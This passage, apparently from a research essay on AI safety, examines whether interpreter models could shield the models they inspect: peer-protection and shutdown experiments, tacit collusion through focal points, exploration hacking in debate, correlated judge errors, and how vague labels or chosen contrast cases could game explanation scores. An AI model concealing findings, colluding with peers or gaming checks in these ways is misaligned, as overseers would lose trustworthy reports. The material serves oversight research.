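A weaker model may be just as lenient, or more so. Within the Qwen3.5 family, which the replication tested from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller models tended to protect the peer more. The researchers don't know why. Safety training may have less effect on small models, or small models may act without understanding the situation. Further training may not remove the tendency. In OLMo-3-7B, the only small model whose training stages the replication compared, the total amount of this behaviour barely changed between stages, but its form did.

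### From grades to activations

The results carry over best to an interpreter that knows which model it is reading and what depends on its report. In the shutdown experiments, the model had both pieces of information and a history with the peer. An interpretability agent may be in a similar position if it learns from its instructions which model it is inspecting and that its findings will decide whether the developer releases that model. It would be unwise to rule out concealment by such an agent.

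An interpreter that labels features from short excerpts often knows neither the subject model's name nor the consequences of its labels, and a single label rarely determines a decision. Claude's regard depended on the name rather than the underlying model, so an interpreter that isn't given a name may have little reason to be partial. Developers could use this by leaving names and consequences out of an interpreter's instructions. This wouldn't work if the excerpts revealed the subject model's identity, and it would be harder to keep such information from an agent that runs its own experiments.

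It is harder to say whether interpreters that translate activations into prose would shield the subject model. They may start as copies of it, which makes the family results relevant, but they are trained to give complete descriptions, and the experiments on grading and regard involved no such training pressure. There is some direct evidence that these interpreters report unflattering material. According to *Section 4b*, Anthropic used one to examine Mythos Preview, and it described a step by an earlier version of the model as "cleanup to avoid detection". In 6.5% of the turns in an audit, it also picked up signs that the model suspected a test but did not say so. The interpreter therefore doesn't hide everything of this kind, but these findings don't show how much else it may have left out.

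To inflate a grade, a model has to state something false when the rules make the right answer plain. An interpreter can help the subject model without breaking an obvious rule, by choosing a vaguer phrase or leaving out a doubtful result. A model that wouldn't falsify a score might still do this, so the rate of inflated grades could understate how often interpreters shield their subjects. It could also overstate it, because most interpretability work doesn't involve another model under threat.

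Researchers could test interpreters directly by adapting the experiment with names. They would plant a known problem in a subject model and give the interpreter the same activations several times, changing only the subject's name and the stated consequences of a bad report. If the interpreter reported the problem less often when the subject was named as a member of its own model family, or when a bad report meant shutdown, the difference would measure its partiality. Lack of skill couldn't explain the difference, because the activations would be identical each time. But an interpreter that recognised the test could still behave well throughout, as the models in the institute's scenarios may have done.

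## Could two models coordinate without exchanging messages?

Tacit coordination relies on prediction instead of messages. It should be easier for an interpreter and a subject model than for most pairs, because the interpreter only has to leave something out. Researchers disagree about how readily very capable systems would coordinate this way and whether people could prevent it by making them compete.

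### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Drexler

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate against humanity even if their goals differed. In his example, one AI designs a machine and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the checker as many paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains more by approving the design than by exposing it.

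The argument holds only if each system can predict the other well enough to rely on it and gains more from cooperating than from exposing the other. People must also be excluded from the deal, which Yudkowsky expects because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He applies the argument to superintelligent systems, so it leaves open whether people could play weaker systems off against each other.

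An interpreter and a subject model only partly fit these premises. The interpreter is unusually well placed to learn the subject model's intentions because it reads the model's internals. But current interpreters miss much of what an activation contains and make up some of what they report, so they could hardly verify that a subject model would keep a bargain. The subject model usually can't study the interpreter at all, and it has little to offer unless it expects to gain power after its release. Current models therefore seem unable to make the kind of bargain Yudkowsky describes. However, an interpreter that shares the subject model's goals doesn't need a bargain, because releasing the subject model already serves those goals.

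Eric Drexler thinks that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, and calls such collusion "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement". In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates the argument from an earlier report and lists six conditions that make collusion harder. He assumes that people can control what information each system receives, and that they can build systems with different histories and opposing roles, such as designers and critics. He claims only that people can arrange groups of AI systems that would fail to collude, not that every group would fail.

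The table applies his six conditions to a single interpreter that is a copy or close relative of the subject model, and to several unrelated interpreters that examine the subject model separately.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | One related interpreter | Several unrelated interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | No, only the interpreter has to act | Yes, all of them would have to keep quiet |
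| Collusion fails unless it is complete | There is nobody else to break ranks | Yes, if people follow up a single alarm |
| The systems differ in history and goals | No | Partly, since their training data may overlap |
| Information flows through few channels | Often, but an omission needs no channel | Yes, if people keep them apart |
| Each system acts once and sees little of what the others do | Often, but the interpreter needs no reply | Yes, so none can check that the others kept quiet |
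| The systems lack shared knowledge of the situation | Depends on the interpreter's instructions | Depends on their instructions |

A single related interpreter most easily meets the conditions that disrupt communication and repeated dealings. These make little difference, because the interpreter can coordinate with the model it reads without either. It doesn't meet the conditions that would help most. Drexler's argument therefore gives no reason to trust a copy that reads the original, but it does give a good reason to add other interpreters.

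Drexler's argument is weaker on how different those interpreters would be. He says that intentional diversity "can almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to align with each other. That is plausible for goals, if developers give the systems opposing tasks. But models from different developers may have learned from much the same text, which could lead them to the same choices or mistakes.

### Focal points

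People can also coordinate without exchanging messages or reading anyone's code. The economist Thomas Schelling described how two people who have to meet in New York, but can't contact each other, might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Each expects the other to think of it, even though many other places would work just as well. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

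Copies of a model are good at finding focal points because whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the other. Suppose that two models must pick the same one of ten options. If both choose at random, they match 10% of the time. If both are copies that pick the same favourite 90% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the rest, they match 81% of the time. If they have different favourites but pick them just as often, they match only 2% of the time. So a model doesn't have to be especially clever to coordinate with a copy, because it can make the choice that comes naturally and expect the copy to do the same.

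An interpreter's task is easier still, because omitting something helps the subject model even if the subject model didn't expect it. Omission is also an obvious choice for an interpreter that wants to help, since the alternative is to invent something a reader might check.

Prediction becomes more important when the interpreter has to choose what to leave out. Test cases would expose an interpreter that left out everything, so it would have to pick the findings that the subject model would be most likely to hide. A copy of the subject model could predict these from what it would hide itself. A subject model that expected a copy to interpret it could also be less careful about the kinds of behaviour it predicted the copy wouldn't report. An unrelated interpreter might leave out the wrong findings, even if it had some reason to favour other models.

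There is more evidence that models can coordinate when they can communicate. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) instructed models to work together to mislabel features, and the AI overseer flagged none of the labels. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being asked, but METR's account shows that they had a message channel. Neither case shows that models can coordinate without messages.

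### Paying a second interpreter to disagree

The main way to discourage a model from staying silent about a problem is to reward another model for reporting it. Suppose two interpreters have found the same problem, and each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the other will do. An interpreter that reports the problem earns a reward b. If both stay silent, people release the subject model and each interpreter gains S. If only one stays silent, the silent one loses L, perhaps because the developers retrain it.

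An interpreter that expects the other to stay silent with probability s can expect sS − (1 − s)L from its own silence. This is more than b only if

s > (b + L) / (S + L).

With b = 1, S = 3 and L = 2, an interpreter would have to be more than 60% sure that the other will stay silent for silence to be its better choice. If L is 7, the threshold rises to 80%, and if b is greater than S, silence is never the better choice. A copy might well be 80% sure, because it can consult its own inclinations, while an unrelated interpreter has less evidence.

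The same formula helps show where Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree. Yudkowsky has in mind systems that can predict each other, so s is high, and that stand to gain a share of the universe, so S is enormous. If S = 100 and L = 2, an interpreter would stay silent even if it thought there was only a 3% chance that the other would too. Drexler wants people to keep s low by using diverse systems with little information about each other, and to assign some of them to find fault. His approach looks more promising for current interpreters, which probably have little or no stake in a subject model's release.

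The calculation assumes that a model wants rewards and weighs them against its other goals. In practice, developers use rewards during training to make some behaviour more likely, and the model may not care about them afterwards. An interpreter that competed hard in training could still keep quiet later, when nobody is grading it.

Debate is the best-developed scheme of this kind. Two models argue about the answer to a question in a zero-sum game before a human judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which each debater can inspect the other's internals and win by presenting evidence of deception. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly suggests that debaters could use interpretability tools to argue that an opponent is lying.

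Google DeepMind also warns that training a model against such tools makes the tools untrustworthy. This is a problem for debate, which is mainly a training method. If a debater loses whenever its opponent finds something suspicious in its activations, training will favour debaters whose activations reveal less. Developers could avoid this by having two interpreters argue about a third model and not using the outcome to train that model.

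In such a contest, one interpreter would write the report and the other would look for what it left out. An accusation is easier to check than a report that finds no problems, because the critic has to point to a particular feature or experiment that people can examine. But a critic rewarded for persuading a judge may also invent problems, and people would need time to check these too.

### What debate assumes about the debaters

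Debaters can be copies of one model, as they are in the 2020 proposal, but each must try to win. The scoring encourages this by making the game zero-sum, so the debaters can't both gain by cooperating. However, the scoring covers only what happens inside the game. If two interpreters both want people to release the subject model, a small loss in the debate may be worth accepting to bring that about.

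*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, and lists several assumptions that still need support. One is that the debaters don't engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a highly rewarded strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. Two interpreters could do this by never looking closely at each other's omissions. Neither would then earn the reward for exposing an omission, so training would never reinforce looking for them.

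Another assumption is that the stakes are low enough to tolerate occasional mistakes. This suits an interpreter that labels a million features, but not one whose clean report people use to decide whether to release a model, because one omission may be enough to cause serious harm. The sketch includes ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes uses, but its main case doesn't cover them.

The remaining problem can arise even if both debaters do their best to win. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. For example, it might claim that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater can't say which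 claim is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. An interpreter could similarly claim that each of a thousand components is harmless, and its opponent might have good evidence of deception somewhere without being able to locate it.

### What prover-estimator debate adds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a human can judge one directly. The prover gains only if it correctly says which way the estimator is wrong, and the gain depends on the size of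 the error.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's error is only about 10 percentage points, and the prover gains little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. But the computation needed grows steeply with the number of subclaims at each step, so the prover has to divide its claim into a few parts at a time.

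An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the six researchers found and corrected the error.

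A clean report is much less stable than the drug example, because it is false if even one component is hiding something. If it rests on 1,000 components at once, ρ is 1,000, and an error rate of 0.1% for each could be enough to overturn it. The prover can make each step more stable by repeatedly halving the set of components, which gives ρ = 2. But with ten such steps, enough for 1,024 components, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/2,048, where the final step's maximum payoff is 1. Developers would need a great many debates to distinguish this from zero. When no stable argument exists, the rules reject the prover's claim even if it is true, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

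The proof also requires a human to judge the last subclaim correctly. In the drug trial example, someone can read the study. A claim about an activation would have to end in something equally checkable, such as whether the subject model's answer changes when people switch off a component.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover applies only if the estimator tries to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. But if the estimator simply accepted a false clean report, and the prover never challenged the estimator's probabilities, the prover would earn as much as the proof guarantees to an honest one. Normal training should discourage this, because the estimator could do better by disagreeing. If it never tries to disagree, though, developers can't tell from the payoff whether the two models have found the truth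 or are both leaving a false report unchallenged.

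## Can two models miss the same thing without meaning to?

A second interpreter helps only if it detects problems that the first one misses. Two honest interpreters can miss the same problem because their errors are correlated. This can look like collusion from outside, since in both cases neither model reports the problem.

Suppose two interpreters each miss 20% of the problems in the subject models they examine. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of the problems (0.20 × 0.20). Now suppose that 10% of the problems lie in a blind spot the interpreters share, and that each interpreter independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% alone, made up of the 10% in the blind spot and a ninth of the remaining 90%. But both miss 11.1% (10% + 90% × 1/81), almost three times as many as before. Adding more interpreters with the same blind spot barely helps:

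| Number of interpreters | Problems that all of them miss, if misses are independent | Problems that all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Testing each interpreter separately can't reveal a shared blind spot, because each finds 80% of the problems whether or not they share one. People have to compare the problems each one missed. In the earlier example, one clean report from a willing interpreter left a 2.3% risk that the subject model was hiding something. A second clean report lowers the risk to 0.5% if the two interpreters' errors are independent, but only to 1.3% if they share the blind spot.

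With the blind spot, the correlation between the two interpreters' misses is 0.44, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always miss the same problems. Researchers have measured similar correlations between current models, but on exam questions and grading tasks rather than on reading activations.

### The same wrong answers

When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would produce a match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.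 Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models.

In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. Accurate models also matched more often than inaccurate ones, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the best interpreter from each of two companies may therefore give less variety than it seems to.

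Two models can make the same mistakes often enough to look suspicious without planning to. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,000, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models. There may be an unpublished one, but the models are very unlikely to have planned to match, since each answered exam questions by itself and gained nothing by agreeing. If two interpreters left out the same findings this consistently, people would suspect collusion, because the omissions would help the subject model.

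### When the judge makes the subject's mistakes

An interpreter can also share errors with the model it reads. The closest measurements come from models that grade other models' answers.

To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree a great deal without having anything else in common. The researchers' measure, called CAPA, removes this effect:

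CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance, across all questions, that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas a measure that recorded only right and wrong would count them as agreement.

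Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher grades from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models tend to resemble good judges. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

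Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key will accept another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same one. This requires no loyalty to the other model. An interpreter could go wrong in the same way. If the subject model has absorbed a false belief about a drug's safe dose and the interpreter shares it, the interpreter may label the feature for that belief "correct dosage information" and see no reason to report it. The risk is probably greatest when the interpreter starts as a copy of the subject model.

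Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They couldn't explain why, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. But if the trend continues, it will be harder to find a capable interpreter whose mistakes differ from the subject model's.

### How many opinions are in a panel?

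Two newer studies measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.39), so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, adding more such judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right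 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Some of those judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

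Choosing judges from different developers didn't reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one, it averaged only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies were still more accurate without the others, at 93.3%. Weaker models can therefore make a panel's mistakes less correlated, but they are also wrong more often.

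An average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate a group of judges failing because of a shared bias. The panel's majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent. So a low average across ten interpreters would not rule out that three of them always miss the same thing.

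### Asking the same interpreter again

Mahran proves that running one interpreter several times can't make it sensitive to anything new. In his account, every judge sorts what it sees into groups of things it can't tell apart and gives everything in a group the same verdict. Running the same judge again doesn't change its groups. Adding a different judge helps only if it can distinguish two things that none of the existing judges can.

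His example uses solutions to a maths problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 kinds of solution. A judge that reads only the answer can sort solutions into ten groups, but it can't spot flawed reasoning however often it runs. A judge that reads only the reasoning can sort them into just two groups, but adding it lets the pair distinguish all 20 kinds, because it checks something the first judge doesn't.

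Mahran's proof treats a judge's perception as fixed and exact, but real models are noisier, so a second run may catch what the first overlooked by chance. In the example of the two interpreters, if the misses outside the blind spot were random slips, repeated runs could bring one interpreter's miss rate down from 20% towards 10%, but no lower. Experimental results are consistent with this limit. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same small model twice from different random starting points, the second judge added only as much as 0.11 of an independent judge. Kohli found that rewording the instructions or making the answers more random changed almost nothing, and that asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

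A second interpreter may therefore be more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. If one interpreter labels features from example texts, another could switch those features off and measure how the subject model's answers change.

### Misleading safety assessments without a schemer

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, apply the same concern to safety research as a whole. They consider a plan in which AI agents study the next model and combine their findings into an overall estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even without sabotage.

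Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and readings of activations, and judge how well it predicts behaviour after release. People are unreliable at such judgements, so they can't reliably correct an agent that makes them badly. An agent may misjudge what a single experiment shows. Or every experiment may be sound, but the agent that combines the results may make the mistake in the earlier example of the ten papers.

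Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend not to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the subject model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Since many agents share weights, training data and training methods, their errors are likely to coincide.

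Some links between results are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are hidden or appear only when circumstances change. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here the developer might deploy the model before that happens.

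This argument does not rest on measurements, and its least certain step is the claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research. Kohli's comparison offers some support for that claim. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and judging sentences is very different from judging safety research.

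One response would be to base the assessment on a few key results, leaving fewer links to understand. But if an agent picks the results, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also consider breaking the assessment into parts that people can judge, as in debate, but they think existing methods lack a good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked.

### Telling shared error from concealment

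How hard a problem is to find seems to explain little of why two interpreters would both honestly miss it. In Kohli's data, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges with the same error rates would have been, and difficulty explained 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between frontier judges was 0.465 before adjusting for difficulty and 0.467 after. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, and Hossain and colleagues by how smaller models did, but these measures may not match what is hard for a frontier model.

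Whether an interpreter misses hard things more often than easy ones is poor evidence of whether it is concealing something. Its misses may not follow difficulty even when it is honest, and a capable interpreter could conceal things by leaving out only what a weaker one might plausibly have missed.

A more informative test is whether the interpreters' misses depend on what is at stake for the subject model. Developers could plant pairs of problems that are about equally hard to find but have different consequences. One might be a habit of mentioning a certain city, and the other a habit of overstating test results, which would probably lead to retraining. If two interpreters both found the harmless habits and both missed the serious ones, concealment would be a more likely explanation. But there could be an innocent reason, such as safety training that makes models vague about bad behaviour.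 The experiment suggested earlier, which keeps the activations the same and changes only the stated consequences, would help to rule this out, because an innocent blind spot should stay the same whatever consequences the interpreter expects.

Developers would need about 290 planted problems of each kind for such a test to have an 80% chance of showing a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting rare, selective omissions would take far more.

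Tests for concealment also need honest interpreters of similar skill for comparison. Mahran points out that no behaviour is evidence of concealment by itself, because some honest agent could behave exactly the same way. In his maths example, a simple test flags a judge that honestly misreads an 8 as a 3, but not one that can see the flawed reasoning and pretends it can't.

An unrelated interpreter can help find a problem that the original missed, but its success doesn't show why the original missed it. The new interpreter may lack the original's blind spot, or it may have no tendency to protect the subject model. Adding noise to the original interpreter's weights, as in the experiments on deliberate underperformance, might help distinguish these explanations. If the interpreter then began to report the missing findings, that would suggest it had been able to detect them all along. With an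 honest blind spot, there would be no concealment for the noise to disrupt. The test requires access to the interpreter's weights, which outside auditors usually lack.

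## Does a high explanation score show that the explanation is true?

An interpreter's motives would matter less if people could check its explanations directly. The usual check is an explanation score, which measures how well someone can predict or rebuild the subject model's activations from the explanation. A high score means the explanation carries information about the activations, but a false explanation can carry that information too.

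### Predicting activations from a label

For a label, the score measures how closely the predicted activations agree with the real ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

aᵢ is the feature's real activation on word i, and pᵢ is the activation that a model predicted from the label. ā and p̄ are their averages, and Σ means the sum over all the words. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Simpler tests measure only how often the model correctly predicts whether the feature is active somewhere in a text.

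Suppose a feature fires on three texts about cyberattacks on banks and stays silent on three about cooking. An interpreter labels it "banking". Anyone who used this label would predict all six texts correctly, so r = 1, but the label is wrong. The feature actually responds to cyberattacks on any target, as further texts would reveal:

| Texts (three of each) | The feature | Prediction from "banking" | Prediction from "cyberattacks on banks" | Prediction from "cyberattacks" |
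|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on banks | Fires | Right | Right | Right |
| Cooking | Stays silent | Right | Right | Right |
| Banking without an attack | Stays silent | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Cyberattacks on hospitals | Fires | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Adding the three ordinary banking texts to the original six lowers the score of "banking" from 1 to 0.5, even though the label and the feature are unchanged. Texts that separate a label from competing labels are called contrast cases, and the reliability of a score depends on how good they are.

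Many tests use weak comparison texts. *DECODE* (2026), for example, compares texts that activate a feature with randomly chosen texts that don't. If 1% of all texts are about banking, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. Even if one turns up, a single wrong prediction in 50 hardly affects the score. An interpreter could exploit this to hide a finding. If a feature responds to misleading a supervisor, the label "workplace conversations" would still do well against random texts, because few of them are set in a workplace.

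Some researchers add harder cases. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 texts that activate the feature, 10 that don't activate it at all and 10 near misses. If all 10 near misses were ordinary banking texts, the label "banking" would be right for every active text but only half of the inactive ones, for an average of 75%.

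Whoever picks the contrast cases has to be trustworthy, because the choice can decide the result. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model reads the label and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the researchers measure the real activations. Suppose a feature that responds to attacks is wrongly labeled "banking". An honest model would probably write about loans and accounts, and the low activations would expose the mistake. A colluding model could write five stories about attacks on banks, and the label would get a misleadingly high score even though the measurements were genuine.

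Choosing cases by a fixed rule leaves less room for this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder cases from texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires, so no model has to judge which texts are relevant. The rule works only if the autoencoder has a suitable similar feature, such as one for ordinary banking. People could also choose the cases after the interpreter has submitted its label.

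The collection of texts also matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the testing pipeline and points out that the collection determines which features researchers can score. If it contains nothing about misleading a supervisor, a feature that represents this behavior may never fire and so never get a score.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a similar warning from OpenAI's researchers, who introduced automatic labelling in 2023. They warned that a label can score well because it describes something that merely tends to occur with what the feature responds to, and that such a label may fail on different texts.

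### Rebuilding activations from a description

Natural language autoencoders use a different score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E|h − h′|² / E|h − h̄|²

Here h is a real activation, h′ is the version rebuilt from the description, and h̄ is the average of the real activations in the test. The squared distance |h − h′|² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in h and h′. E means the average over the test.

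For example, suppose the two activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so their average is (2, 2). Each is at a squared distance of 8 from the average. If the rebuilt versions are (3, 1) and (1, 3), each is at a squared distance of 2 from its original, and FVE = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Perfect copies would score 1, and returning the average every time would score 0.

Anthropic's method, published in May 2026, produces the description and the rebuilt activation as follows:

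1. Researchers run text through the subject model and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in the middle of a fixed prompt, in a place where it would normally receive a word. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing the original activation and produces a new activation.
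4. The researchers compare the two activations. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Plain copies didn't train well because the verbaliser, which had never received an activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training roughly doubled it.

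The main training rewards only how accurately the activation is rebuilt. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up, so a reconstructor can evidently work from text that means nothing to a person. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its writing style keep the descriptions in readable English, but neither ensures that they are true.

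Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains it. They imagine a description that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

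An intervention can test the explanation itself. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if the feature had played no part in the answer. But this kind of test takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so an automatic score is attractive.

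Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. One description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of poetry with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the subject model's activation made the model switch to the new rhyme about half the time. This response is decent evidence, separate from the FVE, that the description had picked out something the model used.

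### How much of a description is invented?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the interpreter for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the interpreter's claims against those texts. The texts supported 64% of claims about their themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about finer details. The share of unsupported claims therefore ranged from 36% to 76%, close to the 35% to 75% that a critic of the method has quoted.

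The false claims were usually on topic. For example, the interpreter described a text about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the text never named. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the tool to generate hypotheses, which people then test by other means. This worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker before anything in the prompt indicated this. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

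Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of a language switch against the training data. They may have no independent record for checking a description of a hidden goal, unless someone deliberately trained that goal into a test model. The objection is fair, but a description that points researchers to the right place to look is still useful, even if they can't treat it as evidence.

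### A high score from almost entirely false statements

Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. One had a normal warm start, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. A statement counted as "plausible" if it was true of the text, since nobody knew the truth about the model's computation.

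| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

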